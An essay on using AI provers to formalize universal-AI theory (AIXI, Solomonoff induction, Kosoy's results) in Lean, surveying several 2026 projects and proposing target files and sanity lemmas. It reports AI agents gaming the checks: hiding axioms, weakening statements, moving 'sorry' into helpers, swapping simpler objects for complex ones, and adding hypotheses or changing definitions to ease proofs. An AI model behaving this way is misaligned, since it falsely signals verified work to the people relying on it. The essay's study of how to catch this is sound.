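Lean has checked one result from Kosoy's wider research programme, but it concerns prediction. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) answers Kosoy's question about two measures of string complexity. The first is the size of the smallest program that builds the string by interleaving shorter strings, as abc and 123 interleave to a1b2c3. The second is the number of letters and copying rules needed to describe the string. Each rule copies symbols from evenly spaced positions to later evenly spaced positions. Both measures are meant as tractable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. Kosoy has a polynomial-time predictor whose number of mistakes on a string of length n is at most about log n times the second measure.

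Kosoy proved that the second measure exceeds the first by at most a factor of order n^(1/3), and asked whether this bound could be improved. Mayer proves that the factor is at most 2n^(1/4), and that no smaller exponent works for all strings. For a string of length 10^12, this lowers the bound from about 45,000 to 2,000. The predictor's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the first measure with only a logarithmic loss. Whether another polynomial-time predictor can achieve a logarithmic loss remains open.

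The Lean proof covers all of Mayer's own definitions and arguments, except some side comparisons that rest on other people's results. It also includes Kosoy's theorem that the second measure never exceeds a restricted version of the first. The project contains no credal sets, policies or rewards, so it would be more useful for a library on efficient prediction than for one on infra-Bayesian agents.

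## Using AI provers to formalize the textbook theory

Most of the theory of Solomonoff induction and AIXI is in one textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter published with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024. AI systems can now translate books like this into Lean with very little help, but they leave gaps and sometimes prove a weaker theorem that looks like the book's.

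### How a book becomes a Lean project

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel et al., 2026) describes AutoformBot, a system of cooperating AI agents run on 26 open-access textbooks. A script first lists every definition, lemma and theorem in a book. An orchestrator agent turns the list into a graph of tasks, in which work on a theorem can't start until the definitions and lemmas it depends on are done. Worker agents take the tasks that are ready. Each worker writes Lean in its own copy of the project and uses the error messages to repair the code until it compiles. A reviewer agent compares the result with the book and rejects it if, for example, the worker has added a hypothesis that isn't in the book. When a task fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes advice for the next worker.

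After accepted work is merged into the shared project, three AI judges score each statement from 0 to 5. One scores its faithfulness to the book, one the integrity of its proof and one the quality of its code. A statement needs at least 3 from each judge. The judges can search a graph of everything a theorem depends on, since it may depend on a "sorry" through several lemmas.

On a short book about combinatorics, the full system completed 77% of the statements using 600 million tokens, the units in which AI models read and write text. Without the agent that runs these evaluations, it completed 51% with the same number of tokens. Keeping a growing project working also takes a lot of effort. *M2F* (2026), an earlier pipeline for textbooks, lists repeated repairs to get the whole project to compile among the tasks that take up most of the effort in formalization.

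### Results on 26 textbooks

AutoformBot formalized 2,855 of 4,007 textbook statements (71%) in about 484,000 lines of Lean. Each book took about a week, and people contributed at most a few messages of general advice per day. The success rate ranged from 99% for real analysis to 40% for representations of Lie groups. The hardest statements often needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the book develops. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

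The runs used the equivalent of 183 billion input tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that comes to about $916,000, or $320 for each statement that passed. The same calculation gives $17 per statement for real analysis and about $3,100 for Lie groups.

Of these subjects, probability theory (84 of 100 statements succeeded) and the theory of computation (84 of 118) are the closest to universal AI. If the AIXI textbook has 300 statements, which is a guess, then at the average rates for those two books, formalizing it would cost about $47,000 and about 70 statements would fail. Today's models would presumably do better.

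These success rates depend on how accurate the AI judges are. To test this, Rammal and colleagues asked mathematicians who know Lean to review the combinatorics book, where 37 of 39 statements had passed. The experts accepted most of it but rejected two results that rested on unproved axioms. They also found a lemma that assumes an equation it should prove, and a theorem whose first half omits a group action. The judges had failed only two statements, so they missed some of these defects. In one place, the AI prover had corrected the book by adding a condition without which a theorem of Kronecker's is false. The review covered one of the easier books, so it is weak evidence about the other 25.

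Some workers cheated by hiding axioms deep in the project, weakening statements or moving a "sorry" into a helper lemma. When the reviewers became stricter, the workers hid their axioms more subtly. The most disruptive trick was to replace a complicated basic object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler one, because every later theorem about manifolds could then inherit the mistake. In the AIXI textbook, the corresponding basic objects are semimeasures and environments.

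### Projects with more human involvement

*lf-lean*, which the verification company Theorem published in February 2026, translates the Rocq textbook *Logical Foundations* into Lean. It avoids the problem of faithfulness because its source is already formal. For each of the book's 1,276 statements, a program generates a theorem that must be proved for the Lean version to count as equivalent. AI models handled 1,237 statements alone. Six very hard ones blocked the rest until people solved them in about 15 hours, after which the models finished the remaining statements. The equivalence check has to follow the structure of a statement, because all true statements are logically equivalent and a model could otherwise translate every theorem as "True". A program could not generate such a check from a book in English, because the book's statements are not formal.

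*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes the first of two projects known as Clawristotle, a proof of a new theorem about plasmas at equilibrium. Ilin supervised several AI systems for about 50 hours and wrote no code himself. When a lemma was hard, the main coding agent, Claude Code, tended to add it to the main theorem as an assumption, which Ilin calls hypothesis creep. After four days the theorem had 42 hypotheses, which Ilin eventually reduced to 12. He told the agent that he preferred a "sorry", because it leaves the gap visible. Reservoir's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research* also lists the second project, on a theorem of Grothendieck's about the cohomology of sheaves.

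In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) formalized 11 papers on economics and computation, seven of them his own. For each paper, the AI has to put the definitions and theorem statements into one short file without proofs, and a person only has to check that file. Garg still calls this check the main bottleneck.

| Project | Result | Time and money | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoformBot | 2,855 statements, 484,000 lines | A week per book, 183 billion tokens | Occasional general advice |
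| lf-lean | 1,276 statements | 15 hours of human work | Solving six hard statements |
| Plasma theorem | 1 theorem, 10,445 lines | 10 days, $6,300 at API prices | 50 hours of supervision |
| Grothendieck's theorem | 1 theorem, 5,061 lines | 35 days, $15,000 at API prices | Fixing definitions, auditing the final statement |
| EconCSLib | 11 papers, 95,000 lines of shared library | Per paper, under a week of a $200-a-month plan | Checking each paper's statement file |

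The statement counts aren't comparable, since a statement in *Logical Foundations* may be a textbook exercise, while the plasma theorem took thousands of lines of estimates. Still, even the most expensive of these projects cost little compared with the years of expert work that large formalizations used to take.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 35 times as many lines as AutoformBot wrote for all 26 books. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that by the next day he had compiled all 175,187 files, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and run it through a second, independently written kernel. The AIXI textbook contains mostly known theorems with proofs of a few pages. After November, it is hard to argue that the difficulty of finding formal proofs for them holds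 the project back.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was also fixed before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described Mathlib's version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier. To check the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities put this statement in a small file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. Any clumsy auxiliary definitions in the proof do no harm, because the statement doesn't mention them. But a theorem about AIXI mentions environments, mixtures, policies and values, and nobody has vetted formal definitions of these.

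A proof assistant can verify a proof that no one understands. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, which he wrote with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. This is less of a problem when formalizing a textbook, because the explanation already exists.

### An order for the textbook

The book opens with background on probability, computability and information theory. It then covers sequence prediction, context tree weighting, AIXI and its optimality, other universal agents, groups of agents and practical approximations. It ends with safety and philosophy, which contain little to formalize.

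Formalization should start with prediction, building on Milovanov's library. Histories, policies, values and environments with an end state come next, along with the proof that an optimal policy exists. After that, AI agents can work on most of the optimality results in parallel, since Bayes-optimality, value convergence and Thompson sampling share definitions but need different tools. The exact levels of uncomputability can wait because few other results depend on them. Theorems about groups of AIXI-like agents should come last because they need reflective oracles.

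Work on formalizing context tree weighting can start on the first day. This prediction method averages over all models in which the next bit depends on a variable number of preceding bits, up to a maximum D. It keeps a tree with one node for each possible string of up to D recent bits. Each node's value is the average of a simple estimate, based on the bits that followed its string, and the product of its two children's values. Nodes at the bottom of the tree just use the estimate. The central theorem is that the value at the root equals the weighted average over all the models. For D = 5, a tree of 63 nodes replaces a sum over 458,330 models. Everything is a finite sum of fractions, so Lean can evaluate small cases, where a wrong definition would soon give a wrong number.

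### Where a literal translation would go wrong

Textbooks leave many conventions to the reader, so an AI translator has to choose them, and it has an incentive to choose whichever ones make the proof short. Four places in this theory look especially risky. For each, a short lemma that is true under the right definition and false under the easy one would expose the mistake.

| Source of the error | Version that is too easy | Lemma that exposes it |
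|---|---|---|
| Constants not written out | Each string may have its own constant | The fair coin doesn't dominate "always 0" |
| Semimeasure conventions | Every semimeasure is a probability measure | A machine that prints one 0 and stops defines a semimeasure |
| "Computable" left informal | Each value ν(x) may have its own program | The measure concentrated on the halting sequence isn't lower semicomputable |
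| Histories of probability zero | The value after such a history is 0 | If every reward is 1, the value is positive even after an action the policy never takes |

The fair coin assigns probability 2^(−n) to a string of n zeros, while "always 0" assigns it probability 1. Because 2^(−n) tends to 0, no single positive constant works for every n, so the fair coin does not dominate "always 0". It would if the constant could depend on the string.

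The halting sequence has a 1 in place n if program n halts and a 0 otherwise. The measure concentrated on it takes only the values 0 and 1. For any one string, a trivial program therefore prints the right value, but no single program can do this for all strings.

The error in the last row arises if the AI computes values from conditional probabilities, because of Lean's convention for 0/0.

Some errors are in the theorem and not in any definition. Take value convergence: for every policy π and every environment μ in the class, the mixture's estimate of π's value converges to the true value, with probability 1 along the histories that π produces in μ. A natural translation, slightly simplified, is

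```
theorem value_convergence (hμ : μ ∈ M) (π : Policy) :
  ∀ᵐ h ∂(histories μ π),
    Tendsto (fun t => V ξ π (h.take t) - V μ π (h.take t))
      atTop (𝓝 0)
```

Here M is the class of environments, ∀ᵐ means "for almost every", h.take t is the history up to step t, and the last two lines mean that the difference between the two values tends to 0.

This matches the sentence in English almost word for word. But suppose the library defines V as the plain discounted sum of future rewards, without dividing by the remaining discount Γ, which is the simpler choice for most other theorems. Then both values lie between 0 and Γ(t+1), which tends to 0, so their difference tends to 0 whether or not the agent learns anything. With discount factors 0.9, 0.81 and so on, an environment that always gives reward 1 and one that never gives any have values within 0.00024 of each other after 100 steps. The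 proof takes a few lines and needs no probability theory. In the corrected version, the last two lines are

```
    Tendsto (fun t => (V ξ π (h.take t) - V μ π (h.take t)) / Γ (t + 1))
      atTop (𝓝 0)
```

and the proof needs the relative-entropy argument or the merging theorem.

Garg's workflow includes an automatic check that might miss the error. A language model that hasn't seen the paper translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a second model compares the result with the original. Here the translation would read "the difference in value tends to 0 almost surely", which matches the textbook's wording, so the second model would find no mismatch unless it also looked up the definition of V.

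A better clue is that the easy proof never uses hμ, the assumption that μ is in the class. Lean's style checks can warn about this. If an AI deletes the assumption to silence the warning, it has "proved" that the agent learns the value even in environments outside the class, which should alarm any reviewer. A still safer check is to define the conclusion under its own name and prove that it fails where it should. For example, the values of "always reward 1" and "never any reward" should not converge to each other, but under the wrong version of the conclusion they do.

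### Target files and Comparator

A proposal on the funding site Manifund would formalize parts of AI safety mathematics, including work by Kosoy and older results such as logical induction. A person first writes a short article that contains only definitions and the statements of theorems and conjectures. The person then writes a Lean target file that follows the article, with a "sorry" in place of each nontrivial proof and sanity lemmas like those in the table. AI systems write most of the proofs in separate solution files. Comparator, one of the two tools that the Lean community used on the Riemann hypothesis, then checks that each solution matches its target.

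The proposal's author has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. If the target file is fixed, a solution with a changed definition no longer matches it. The author would leave some definitions to the AI, if the theorems in the target file determine their meaning. The value function could be one of these, but the file would have to state its bounds as well as the Bellman recursion.

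Formal statements written by people can be wrong too. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers corrected 118 of the 371 formal statements in ProofNet, a well-known handwritten benchmark. It also explains that no sound automatic method can compare a formal statement with an informal one. After Ilin announced his plasma theorem, Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Mathlib, noticed that it assumed an analytic function where Ilin had meant a smooth one. The two assumptions differ by one symbol in Lean, and neither Ilin nor the AI had noticed the mistake in ten days. Gouëzel had checked only that line, and he wondered how many other errors there were. At his suggestion, Ilin added a proof that some solution satisfies all the hypotheses, so the theorem is not true merely because its assumptions contradict each other.

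AI provers can find false statements in a target file as well as prove true ones. Aristotle, a prover that Ilin used for individual lemmas, proved 111 of the 220 statements he submitted and disproved 28. Ilin found the disproofs arguably more valuable than the proofs. For the AIXI textbook, an AI should be free to prove that a target is false, but a person should decide how to correct it. The negative results about bad priors would make good additional targets.

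The textbook's authors would be the best people to write or review the target file. Garg knew what his own theorems were supposed to mean, and Catt has already formalized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4. If checking one statement took half an hour, 300 statements would take 150 hours, about a month of full-time work.

The finished library will also need maintenance. *Lean Pool*, by Ilin (2026), describes an archive of formal projects that AI agents keep up to date. One Lean upgrade broke 97 of the 191 projects it then held. Reservoir's *Tau Ceti* library is probably a better home for the textbook's core. People write and review its roadmaps, AI systems write all the code, and AI reviewers have instructions to look for vacuous and mistranslated statements. It aims to cover foundational material that a graduate student in a field would know, which should include universal mixtures and value functions.

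### Whether proofs are the bottleneck

The Manifund proposal concedes that theoretical AI safety currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. Much of the difficulty is in turning philosophical questions into mathematical ones. For instance, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system, so there is no theorem for a prover to work on.

The objection has less force for AIXI, which has had a precise definition since 2000. But several of its definitions are still disputed. Using a prover won't settle whether missing probability represents the agent's death or its ignorance, which universal machine is natural, or whether an agent that is separate from its environment is the right thing to study.

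The human-written target file is also less useful if the definitions are long. According to the proposal, the approach works best when statements are short compared with proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes formalizing a theory of concurrent programs in Lean. More than 60% of the code was definitions, and the agent sometimes made conceptual mistakes that error messages didn't reveal. The theory of AIXI should be closer to Catt's HOL4 project, where the main definitions were only a small part of the code.

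The author's main reason for going ahead anyway is that AI systems will probably become much better at proving theorems, but it is less clear that people will be able to trust them to write the statements, and no robust tool exists for checking those statements. The author therefore thinks people should practice writing definitions without AI help while the systems are still mostly cooperative. Formal conjectures would also be ready for anyone who later has a lot of computing power to use on them. The author is asking for between $7,000 and $30,000, and the proposal has received no bids.

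AI provers also make it easier to compare definitions, which may be the stronger reason to use them for AIXI. If a library takes the utility of a history that has ended as a parameter, someone who prefers the Choquet value to the recursive one can change that parameter and let AI agents try to repair every theorem. The theorems they can't repair, and especially those they disprove, show what is lost by the change. Ilin's project did something similar on a small scale. He had the main argument proved from a list of abstract properties of the space, so it didn't change when the AI had to rewrite the concrete description of the space.
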